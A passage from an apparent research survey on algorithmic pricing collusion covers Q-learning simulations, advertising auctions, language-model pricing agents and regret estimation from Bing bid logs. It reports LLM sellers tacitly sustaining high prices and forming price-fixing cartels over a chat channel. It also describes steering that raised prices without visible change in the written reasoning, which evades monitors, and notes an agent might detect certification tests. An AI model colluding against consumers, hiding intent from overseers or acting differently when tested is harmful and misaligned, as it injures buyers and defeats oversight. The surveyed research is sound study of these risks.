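Calvano and colleagues found an average profit gain index between 0.70 and 0.90 at every combination of learning rate and exploration they tried, and 0.85 in their main experiment of 1,000 runs. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. In 28% of runs, both sellers settled on the same constant price. In another 37%, they settled on different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two levels.

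| Change to the main experiment | Profit gain index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Random shifts in demand | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

Sellers with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. The 15-price list does not contain the competitive price, and rounding up to the next price on the list would by itself give an index of about 0.12. So sellers priced almost competitively when they could not punish a price cut or cared little about the future.

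To find out why prices stay high, Calvano and colleagues stopped the learning and forced one seller to make the price cut that would earn it the most in a single period. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller, following its table, responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

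Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They point out that after a small forced cut, both sellers charged less than the forced price, which would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point. They also report that in about half of the runs, neither seller could have gained by changing its strategy, given the other's. On this view the sellers are colluding in the economists' sense, because each keeps its price high to avoid the rival's response.

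### High prices from missing feedback

Other researchers have found high prices in simulations where punishment is impossible. The clearest case comes from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who compared two ways of updating the estimates of short-sighted sellers. A version of the logit market with only two prices shows the difference:

| Seller's profit per period | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
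|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 22.3 | 36.8 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 11.8 | 33.7 |

Suppose both sellers charge 1.93, and each last tried 1.47 when its rival was also charging 1.47. Each then estimates that it would earn 33.7 at the high price and 22.3 at the low one, so neither cuts. The second estimate is out of date, because a cut would now earn 36.8, but a seller that updates only its estimate for the price it charged never corrects it. A seller that also works out what the other price would have earned finds the 36.8 at once and cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that sellers that update only the price they charged can sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while sellers that update both price competitively.

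Banchio and Mantegazza explain how sellers can reach the high price together without threats. Suppose both charge 1.47, and each still has an estimate of 25 for 1.93 from an earlier period. As they keep earning 22.3, their estimates for 1.47 fall below 25, and both switch to 1.93 at about the same time. They then earn 33.7 each, so they stay there. If only one had switched, it would have earned 11.8 and gone back. Their estimates move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices, and the two researchers call this "spontaneous coupling".

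Random exploration works against these high prices, because a seller that accidentally cuts its price to 1.47 learns that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin attribute high prices to too little exploration. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, Q-learners that explore enough do not end up with high prices.

In Hansen, Misra and Pai's simulations, high prices come from a different error. The sellers use bandit algorithms that ignore the rival's price, so they cannot respond when the rival cuts it. When the two sellers' price experiments happen to move together, they make the same mistake as Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers.

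In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, Calvano and colleagues distinguish "genuine" from "spurious" collusion. They argue that sellers in the two sets of simulations explore differently. Their own sellers explore by picking random prices. Sellers in the other simulations start with very high estimates of the profit from every price, always choose the price with the highest estimate, and switch only when disappointing profits have lowered that estimate. Calvano and colleagues accept that such sellers can get stuck at high prices by mistake, but maintain that sellers that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

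### What the forced price cut can prove

The reply does not settle whether the forced price cut is a good test of punishment. Den Boer and co-authors showed that the same pattern, in which the rival also cuts its price, prices recover and the forced cut is unprofitable, can come from strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. They argued that a proper test would check every possible deviation, and they ran this check for a market with two prices.

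Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a broader check using all 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, froze their Q-tables and first repeated the original test, whose result held up. The average price was about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. When one learner was forced to cut its price, its rival also lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs.

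They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which helps its rival. In 960 pairs the rival still cut its price, from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found price wars after price rises. A strategy that punishes any departure from the usual prices would also produce this response, so this finding alone does not rule out punishment.

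The recovery may have a simpler explanation. Once learning stops and the tables are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so the full path from any starting point can be traced. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every starting point leads to the same final prices, so prices would recover from any disturbance. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, though they took about 14 periods instead of 5.

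Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the learners respond to real punishment. They matched each one with a scripted rival that charged a high price until undercut, and then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the learners undercut it, and they never restored the high price. A table of this size can hold a punishment strategy, since the two researchers wrote two by hand, but training did not produce one.

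Their most direct challenge is that sellers could have earned more by pricing differently. A forced price cut lasting one period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a seller that knew its rival's table and planned a sequence of prices could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Both sellers were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. This suggests that prices stay high because the sellers have almost stopped exploring and so don't try the changes that would raise their profit.

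This conflicts with the earlier finding that about half of the runs end in mutual best replies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check covered only single price changes, not longer plans. Their main runs also trained for a fixed two million periods and regularly restarted from random prices. When they retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the possible gain fell to 10.4%. The gap did not disappear, but five pairs are too few to say how large it is in the original experiment.

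The dispute matters to regulators because, as *Learning to Charge More* notes, a test that looks for punishment can miss high prices caused by faulty learning.

### Low bids in simulated auctions

Just as sellers gain from high prices, advertisers in an auction gain from low bids, at the platform's expense. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated Q-learning bidders who compete for one slot and value it equally. Bids stayed well below the slot's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions.

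They trace the difference to how much a bidder gains from barely outbidding its rival. Suppose both value the slot at $1 and bid in steps of 5 cents. If the rival bids $0.20 in a first-price auction, the best reply is $0.25, and every higher bid earns less, so bids climb in small steps and stay close together. When both reach $0.95, each earns 2.5 cents per auction on average. An old estimate of the earnings from some low bid is then higher, and the two can drop back to low bids together. In a second-price auction, a bid of $0.25 and a bid of $1 both win at a price of $0.20, so nothing keeps the bids close together.

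Simulated first-price auctions became more competitive when bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does. A bidder can use that number to keep its estimates for every bid up to date. In simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, updating estimates in this way also made sellers compete more.

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids. The low bids disappeared when the Q-learners used other settings for learning and exploration, or when a Q-learner faced a bidder using Exp3 or Thompson sampling, which chooses each bid with the probability that it is the best one. In simulations where bidders' values changed from auction to auction, bids did not systematically depart from equilibrium. They could take thousands of rounds to reach it, but they were not consistently low in the early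 rounds.

They suggest a different reason why some exchanges earned less after switching to first-price auctions. Agencies that bid for advertisers often maximise return on investment (profit divided by cost) instead of profit. In the earlier example, the slot is worth $6, the rival bids between $0 and $10, and a first-price bid of $3 earns the most profit. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and returns (6 − b)/b if it wins, so the expected return is (6 − b)/10, which is largest for the lowest possible bid. In a second-price auction, every win at a price below $6 adds to the return, so bidding $6 is still best. Real rivals would also adjust their bids, but the three researchers find that with few bidders, second-price auctions bring in more revenue even when everyone plays an equilibrium.

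In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) simulate search advertising auctions with several slots and up to five bidders, who have different values and remember past outcomes. They compare Q-learners, which know nothing about the rules, with neural-network bidders, which can calculate what other bids would have earned. They also vary how well informed the Q-learners' starting estimates are.

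Better-informed bidders allocated the slots more efficiently and earned more, while the platform generally earned less. Bids also tended to be lower than standard theory predicts. For example, if five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the four slots receive 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, the platform collects 96 out of a total value of 159 in the theoretical benchmark. With accurate information, revenue in the simulated generalised second-price auctions was always below this kind of benchmark.

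Decarolis and colleagues conclude that platforms shift profit towards themselves when they withhold data from advertisers, as they increasingly do, citing privacy. An advertiser earned more when it knew more than its rivals than when it had less information. The platform's revenue fell further when several advertisers bid through one agency.

Giving bidders more information raised bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations but lowered the platform's revenue in those of Decarolis and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Banchio and Skrzypacz reveal the winning threshold to equal bidders in a first-price auction for one slot, while Decarolis and colleagues give unequal bidders a better understanding of the rules in auctions for several slots. Neither result supports a general rule about how much data a platform should share.

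### A round robin of seven learners

Most pricing simulations match an algorithm with a copy of itself. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) instead paired seven standard learners in every combination, including each with itself. They ran each of the 28 resulting markets ten times for ten million periods.

The two sellers offer identical goods that cost them 0.10, and each chooses among 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36, in steps of 0.013. Nobody buys above 0.36. The cheaper seller serves all 1,000 customers, and if their prices are equal, they split the customers evenly. The three lowest prices, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, make up the competitive region. When both charge 0.126, each earns 13. Undercutting by one step would also earn 13, so neither gains by changing its price.

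Three of the seven learners use only their own profit: Exp3, UCB, and a swap-regret algorithm built on Blum and Mansour's method. UCB adds a bonus to the average past profit of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. Three others use the rival's price to calculate what each price would have earned. The seventh, PPO, is a reinforcement-learning method that gradually adjusts its pricing to raise its cumulative profit.

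Twenty of the 21 markets without UCB ended in the competitive region, compared with 5 of the 7 markets with it. Two copies of UCB competing with each other stayed near the ceiling, at an average price of 0.343. The other two exceptions involved PPO, which reached 0.166 against UCB and 0.219 against weighted fictitious play, a method that chooses the best response to the rival's recent prices.

Work by Hansen, Misra and Pai may explain UCB's high prices. UCB does not randomise, so two copies that try prices in the same order charge the same price in every period. Each then finds that a price of 0.36 earns 130 and a price of 0.113 earns 6.5. Undercutting 0.36 by one step would earn 247, but neither copy discovers this while their prices move together.

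The time it took a market to settle in the competitive region depended mostly on feedback:

| Sellers that can work out what every price would have earned | Periods until the price stays competitive |
|---|---|
| Both | within the first 10,000 |
| One | 50,000 (median) |
| Neither | about 640,000 (median) |

Two copies of the swap-regret learner took about four million periods to reach the competitive price. A seller that learns only from its own sales can therefore spend a long time away from that price, even if it uses a sound algorithm.

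Five of PPO's seven markets became competitive, so valuing future profit is not enough to keep prices high. But the round robin does not include Q-learning, and in its market the cheaper seller takes everything, so sellers have a stronger reason to undercut than in the logit market. Its results therefore don't contradict the high prices that Calvano and colleagues found. It also tests each learner with only one choice of settings.

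### From simulated sellers to real ones

Simulations let researchers change one feature of a market at a time and see exactly what each seller would do in any situation. Calvano and colleagues used them to show that high prices can arise without instructions or communication. This result depends heavily on the details of the simulation. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso let sellers choose among 200 prices instead of 15, with the same training time, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

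Slow learning makes it difficult to apply these results to real markets. A seller that changes its price every hour would need 97 years for 850,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn mutually optimal high prices much faster, though only in some runs. Time is less of an obstacle in advertising, where bidders can compete millions of times.

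A firm could also train its software in a simulator before using it, but the software would meet rivals it had not trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs without further learning, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. When Calvano and colleagues let rematched sellers keep learning in the original experiment, the profit gain index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and co-authors found a similar collapse in a market with 20 prices, but high prices survived rematching when each seller remembered only its own last price.

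Rivals may also use different software. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes a test in which a Q-learner with a neural network exploited an ordinary Q-learner instead of settling with it on a shared high price.

Simulations cannot show which algorithms firms use. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is popular among computer scientists and has few settings to choose, and they acknowledge that little is known about commercial pricing software. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. The share of simulated markets that end with high prices therefore does not estimate how often this happens in real markets.

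## Experiments with language models and people

Q-learning sellers start with no information about business and need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, starts with a good deal of information from its training text and can set a price after reading a few paragraphs. Firms have begun to use such models. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the businesses with generative AI pricing tools. These tools are too new to have produced much public data, so nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory markets.

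### One goal, two wordings

Most of these experiments follow the design of Fish and colleagues, in which two language models compete in the logit market with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. In each of 300 periods, each seller's model receives a written prompt with four parts:

- an instruction to maximise long-run profit
- the cost of a unit and a price that no customer would exceed
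- the results of the last 100 periods
- the plans and insights that the model wrote down in the previous period

The model then writes out its reasoning, makes new plans and sets a price. Each call to the model starts afresh, so these notes are its only record of its earlier reasoning. The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4, which had done best among the candidates at finding the right price when it had no competitor.

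Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differ only in their closing lines. The first repeats the goal and tells the seller not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encourages risky experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over the last 50 periods of the 21 markets run with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. Sellers given the first prompt charged much more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and together earned close to the monopoly profit.

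The sales wording gave the model no new information. Sellers given the profit wording consistently answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price usually sells more units. The sales wording seems to have changed which considerations the model focused on.

Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found the same difference between the two wordings, but at lower prices. With the profit wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the sales wording, 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it.

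Fish and colleagues also report that their findings hold when demand is noisy, when one product is better than the other and when the sellers use different algorithms. The findings hold as well for GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4, though stronger models have come out since.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues split the sellers' plans into 88,419 sentences to find out why prices stayed high. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are about avoiding one. Sellers given the profit wording wrote 60% of those 221 sentences.

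Fish and colleagues then ran a test that would be impossible with human subjects. They rewound each run to an early period and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence from another run, such as a warning that drastic price cuts could start a price war. They did this with three sentences, for each seller, at 12 points in each of the 42 runs, or about 3,000 times in all. The sellers then charged substantially more than they originally had. In a similar test, sentences about undercutting lowered prices, so the sentences affect prices and do not merely accompany them.

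The sellers also followed each other's price changes, both up and down. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the estimated reactions are small. In the figures Garra reprints, a seller given the profit wording carries over 48% of any change in its own price to the next period, plus 10% of any change in its rival's price. If a rival cuts its price by 10 cents, the seller cuts its own by about one cent.

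Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.93 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.66. By these estimates, the other would gradually lower its price by about 5 cents, to 1.88. The undercutter would still earn about 39 per period per 100 potential customers, compared with 33.7 before the cut, so punishment this mild would not deter it. A large cut might draw a stronger response than the small changes that make up most of the data, but the sellers may be cautious more because of price wars they expect than because of any they have experienced.

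Regulators may fail to detect collusion by reading the written plans, despite the role these plans play. Riemer and colleagues (2026) show why in *Position*, a conference paper that argues for certifying pricing agents. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. From past runs they picked the 50 moments that had most raised the sellers' expected profits and the 50 that had most lowered them. They then calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups and added or subtracted it while the model was writing.

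This raised the average price from 1.49, almost the competitive level, to 1.77, yet the written reasoning looked no more collusive. A language model asked whether each text showed collusion put the probability of "yes" between 32% and 34% at every setting. The judgments of a panel of seven other models did not track the change in prices either. Prices can therefore change without any visible change in the text, even though inserting text can also change them.

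### What the seller sees

Bichler and colleagues tested language models in the all-or-nothing market of their round robin, where the cheaper seller serves every customer. They compared two ways for a firm to set up its pricing software:

| | Single price | Price odds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | one price | a probability for each price on a list |
| How often it answers | every period | every 25 or 50 periods |
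| What it reads | the full history, including the rival's prices | a summary of the results |
| Result when both sellers use it | prices stay high | prices fall to the competitive region |

With price odds, the software draws a price from the model's list each period, which is much cheaper than calling the model every time.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the logit market to find out which matters. Prices stayed high when the model had to choose from a fixed list or gave odds instead of a price. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price or replaced the full history with a summary. They ran each version five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

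The models' notes changed in the same way. When sellers had full histories and could see the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, whichever form the answer took. With summaries and hidden rival prices, only 3–6% did. A seller that reads only a summary of its own results is in much the same position as a bandit learner, while one that sees every move its rival makes can consider how the rival would respond to a price cut.

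Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that hiding the rival's prices from just one of two sellers was enough to lower prices. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the logit market. When both sellers saw all prices, they settled at about 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. When one saw only its own results, the average price fell to 1.57. In a typical run, the seller with less information stayed at 1.60 when its rival tried higher prices, and the rival then undercut it at 1.55.

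The setup also affects how well a language model competes against other software. Over 2,000 periods, a language model seller using price odds earned 71–72% of the joint profit against each of four standard learners, including Exp3 and UCB, mostly by undercutting them. These learners take far longer than 2,000 periods to settle, so the result is weak evidence about a longer contest. A single-price language model seller lost to coin betting, a learner that works out what every price would have earned. The learner stayed one or two steps below the language model's high price and earned 71% of the joint profit over 300 periods.

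One of the simplest opponents produced the highest prices. It raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step otherwise. From the third period on, the language model matched its price exactly. A tie splits the customers, so the opponent counted every period as a sale and kept raising its price. By period 21, both sellers had reached the highest price customers would pay, without needing threats, and they stayed there.

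### Four sellers, four models

In most of these markets, both sellers use the same model. Lee put four sellers in the logit market (competitive price 1.33, monopoly price 2.05) and varied whether they used Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or a DeepSeek model. Every seller had a shortened version of the profit wording and could see the last 20 periods.

Undercutting is more tempting than with two sellers. At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 20 per 100 potential customers. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep theirs earns 34, and each of the others drops to 8, which is also what everyone earns at the competitive price. If the cut led all four to charge the competitive price, the undercutter would gain 14 once and then lose 12 in every later period, so its losses would exceed the gain after two periods.

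Lee ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods:

| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
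| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

Claude and Gemini sellers captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers were overpricing rather than competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that most customers bought nothing. Prices in four Gemini runs got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller posted in the first period, and each seller in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

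These sellers rarely punished undercutting once prices had settled. After period 30, Gemini sellers that were undercut by a rival lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Claude sellers changed their prices in only 3% of the periods after period 30. As with the Q-learners in the previous section, prices may stay high partly because sellers have stopped trying alternatives.

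The seller that raises the price does not gain the most from it. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At exactly those prices, out of every 100 customers, each DeepSeek seller serves 25 and earns 19.7, while each Gemini seller serves 20 and earns 16.7. Of the three models that profited from high prices, DeepSeek earned the most in the markets with two models, followed by Claude and then Gemini, the price leader. GPT earned less than all three. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the firm that led prices up would find one that gained little, and that the firm that gained most might never have raised its price.

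Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Pairing Gemini with DeepSeek raised the profit gain index well above the average of their separate markets. The market with one of each model, however, was nearly competitive. None of the seven mixtures showed a significant effect on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence comes from the overall pattern.

Lee used the cheapest version of each model with reasoning set to the minimum, and expects the ranking to change as new versions come out, so these scores may not hold for the four companies' other models. Keppo and colleagues tested a somewhat more capable model, GPT-5-mini, with two sellers. Its prices averaged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned barely more than they would have at the competitive price.

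Some other combinations in Keppo and colleagues' experiments lowered prices. When the prompt told one of two DeepSeek sellers to care only about immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. A Q-learning rival frequently jumped between prices, which kept the market from settling at a high price. But pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one made almost no difference to the final price. The larger model set a steady price early, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

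### Telling sellers not to collude

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt that forbids collusion. Four groups tried a version of this, and their results conflict. Three of them used the two-seller logit market, so their prices are comparable:

| Study | Model | No remedy | With a warning in the prompt | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 2.31 | 1.04 | not tested |
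| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| Riemer and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion parameters | 1.67 | 1.90 | 1.64 |

In the fourth study, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), two firms choose how much of two goods to produce, and the market sets the prices. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival can. Lin and co-authors had earlier shown that language models divide this market, each withdrawing from the good that its rival makes more cheaply. Lee reports that, in the new study, banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

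Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. The small DeepSeek model that Riemer and colleagues used became less rational when they told it to avoid collusion. Its prices rose and its profits fell, and adding Wikipedia's description of a cartel raised prices further, to 2.07. The same prompts worked better on GPT-5.4, a far more capable model.

Capability cannot explain everything, though, because GPT-5 mini is also one of the three models in *Institutional AI*. The type of market may matter more. A seller that sets a price and wants to avoid collusion can simply charge less, but a firm that has left one of two goods to its rival would have to re-enter a business in which it has higher costs. Its specialisation may also look like a sensible business decision.

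The result for GPT-5-mini is also less of a success than it seems. With the warning, the model priced at 1.04, close to cost and well below the competitive price of 1.47, so each seller earned about 2 per 100 customers, a tenth of the competitive profit. The model also priced near cost without the warning when the prompt told both sellers to maximise immediate profit. The warning led to a price near the competitive one, 1.44, only when one of the two sellers could not see its rival's prices. Few firms would keep the warning if it cost them nine tenths of their profit, and Keppo and colleagues add that regulators may be unable to verify that a firm uses it.

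A penalty changes what a seller earns regardless of how the seller interprets its instructions. Garra's penalty multiplies each seller's total past overcharges by a chance of detection that rises with the market price. The sellers do not know the formula and see only that high prices earn less than before. With the profit wording, the penalty lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.51, and the gap between the two wordings was no longer statistically significant.

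Riemer and colleagues instead asked another copy of the model to act as a "warden" and fine the sellers. Its fines came to a few percent of profit and had little effect on prices. Garra's penalties were also small by the end, at about 5% of profit, but they grew whenever a high price persisted, so a seller could reduce them by charging less. Fines that a warden sets by its own judgement are less predictable.

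Garra's most effective remedy was to add a third seller with random prices. Both language models then charged less than that market's competitive price, in every run and with either wording. A regulator cannot easily copy this, because the extra seller needs real goods to sell. Prices below the competitive level are also not a sensible target. Garra ran each condition only seven times, so the ranking of the three remedies is tentative.

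Riemer and colleagues conclude that firms should have to obtain a certificate for a pricing agent before they use it. A tester would let the agent compete against a range of collusive and competitive rivals, and measure prices and profits instead of reading its reasoning. The certificate would apply to a fixed prompt template and would lapse if the firm changed it. However, an agent might recognise the test and price competitively only while it lasts. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that the certificate would also have to cover what data the agent receives, since the same model can price high or low depending on whether it sees its rival's history.

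### Bidding

Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where bidders gain from keeping bids low. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studies language models in repeated Dutch auctions, in which the posted offer improves for the bidders until one of them accepts it. Bidders get better terms if they all hold out, but each is tempted to accept first. When there were few bidders, the models held out for better terms than competition would give them, without communicating. They went back to competing as the number of bidders grew. The paper's simple model of repeated auctions predicts this pattern.

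Sellers collude more explicitly when they can communicate. In a simulated market described in a forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers whose only goal was to maximise profit could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used it to form cartels. One seller proposed to another that they all ask 63 in the next round and said that nobody should undercut. An antitrust investigator would recognise this as price-fixing, unlike the high prices in the other experiments, where the sellers exchanged no messages.

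### People

Economists ran pricing and bidding experiments with people long before they used language models. Those experiments regularly found that high prices are harder to sustain when there are more competitors. "Two are few and four are many," a 2004 paper by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, reports this effect in markets where firms choose quantities.

Language models only partly follow this rule. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two DeepSeek sellers settled on a high price after 195 periods on average, three after 208 and four after 542, while five never did within 1,000 periods. In a typical run with four sellers, prices stayed between 1.55 and 1.65. Yet four Claude sellers in Lee's market reached near-monopoly prices, usually within 15 periods. The number of sellers at which competition returns seems to depend on the model as well as the market.

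Lee also cites experiments by Werner (2021) and by Kasberger and co-authors (2026) that compare algorithms with human subjects in markets with a few sellers. These experiments matter for policy because a pricing agent should often be compared with the person it replaces, and people do not always charge the competitive price either.

A study of managers by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), which Fish and colleagues discuss, suggests how much people vary in their approach to pricing. In answers to open-ended questions, managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with lower cognitive skills preferred to undercut competitors and overestimated how much they would earn by doing so. At work, the managers with lower cognitive skills set lower prices, got into more price wars and made less profit.

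This resembles the difference between the two wordings in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where sellers who wrote more about undercutting also charged less. With managers, however, researchers cannot tell whether the belief in undercutting causes the low prices, because cognitive skill might affect both and they cannot change a manager's belief while keeping everything else the same.

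## What auction logs reveal about advertisers' learning

Many guarantees for advertising auctions assume that advertisers learn without regret. This is hard to check because regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, and the platform sees only the bids.

Economists used to infer advertisers' values from their bids by assuming an equilibrium. If every advertiser already bids as well as it can against the others, an analyst can work backwards from a bid to the value that would make it optimal. Ostrovsky and Schwarz estimated advertisers' values from their bids on Yahoo's search engine and used the estimates to set reserve prices, which raised revenue significantly.

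But bids on these platforms don't look like an equilibrium of the stage game. Hartline notes that they move in cycles and seem to come from algorithms. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tracked thousands of advertisers on Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. The median advertiser's hourly bids typically varied by about 13% around their average.

### Working backwards from bids

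Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser has a fixed value per click and fairly low regret. They find every pair of value and regret consistent with the advertiser's bids, without assuming a particular algorithm or level of regret.

Suppose a platform's log shows five first-price auctions for one slot, and ties go to the advertiser in question:

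| Auction | Highest rival bid | Advertiser's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $2 | wins, pays $2 |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | loses |
| 3 | $2 | $3 | wins, pays $3 |
| 4 | $4 | $5 | wins, pays $5 |
| 5 | $2 | $4 | wins, pays $4 |

The advertiser won four slots for $14. The platform knows everyone's bids, so it can work out what any constant bid would have done. Bidding $4 every time would have won all five slots for $20, which is one more slot for $6 more. If a slot is worth v dollars, the advertiser would have earned v − 6 more that way, so its total regret is at least v − 6. Every other constant bid gives a similar condition:

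| Constant bid | Slots won | Total cost | Total regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | 14 − 4v |
| $2 | 3 | $6 | 8 − v |
| $3 | 3 | $9 | 5 − v |
| $4 | 5 | $20 | v − 6 |
| $5 | 5 | $25 | v − 11 |

With value on the horizontal axis and regret on the vertical axis, each condition is a straight line, and the advertiser's true value and regret must lie on or above all of the lines. The region above several straight lines is always convex. Here its lowest point is at a value of $7 and a regret of $1, where the lines 8 − v and v − 6 cross. If the analyst allows a regret of $3, any value from $5 to $9 fits.

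Nekipelov and colleagues estimate the advertiser's value as the one with the least regret, which is $7 here. At that value the advertiser earned $14, while a constant bid of either $2 or $4 would have earned $15. It therefore earned about 7% less than it would have with the best constant bid, and its average bid of $3.20 was 46% of its estimated value.

Search auctions have several slots and a different payment rule, but the conditions take the same form, with expected clicks and payments in place of slots and costs. Estimates also lose little precision without the equilibrium assumption. In the general case, their error shrinks as fast as with the equilibrium method, except for a factor that grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the sample size and is about 2.4 for a million auctions.

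The method finds the lowest regret that fits the bids under any value the advertiser might place on a click, so the advertiser's true regret may be higher. An advertiser that picks a bid at random and never changes it can appear to have no regret. Nekipelov and colleagues assume that in search auctions each extra click costs more than the last, and under this assumption any constant bid is the best one for some value. Low measured regret is therefore consistent with successful learning, but it does not show that the advertiser learned anything.

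### Bids and regret on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts in one industry. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because these were the most likely to use bidding software. Each account had many listings, each pairing one ad with one keyword, and the researchers estimated a value for every listing.

Advertisers bid about 60% of their inferred values on average. In a typical account, about 30% of listings had almost no regret or negative regret, meaning the advertiser's changing bids did better than any constant bid would have. Regret in the other 70% was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of the profit from the best constant bid, so the average across all listings was about 14%.

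The three researchers suggest that the listings with high regret were still learning. In one listing, regret was high while the advertiser was raising its bid, possibly as an experiment. Bids were also slightly further below the inferred values in listings with more regret. But a week of data from nine accounts cannot show whether regret would have fallen later. The value of a click may also have changed during the week, which would appear as regret under a method that assumes a fixed value. The researchers mention this possibility for the few listings where bids seemed to exceed the value of a click.

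### People whose values were known

Nobody outside the companies knew what a click was worth to the Bing advertisers, so researchers could not check the estimates. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people, assigning each a value between 21 and 45 coins per click. The participants played in groups of five for 25 minutes, with one auction per second for five ad positions, and could change their bids at any time.

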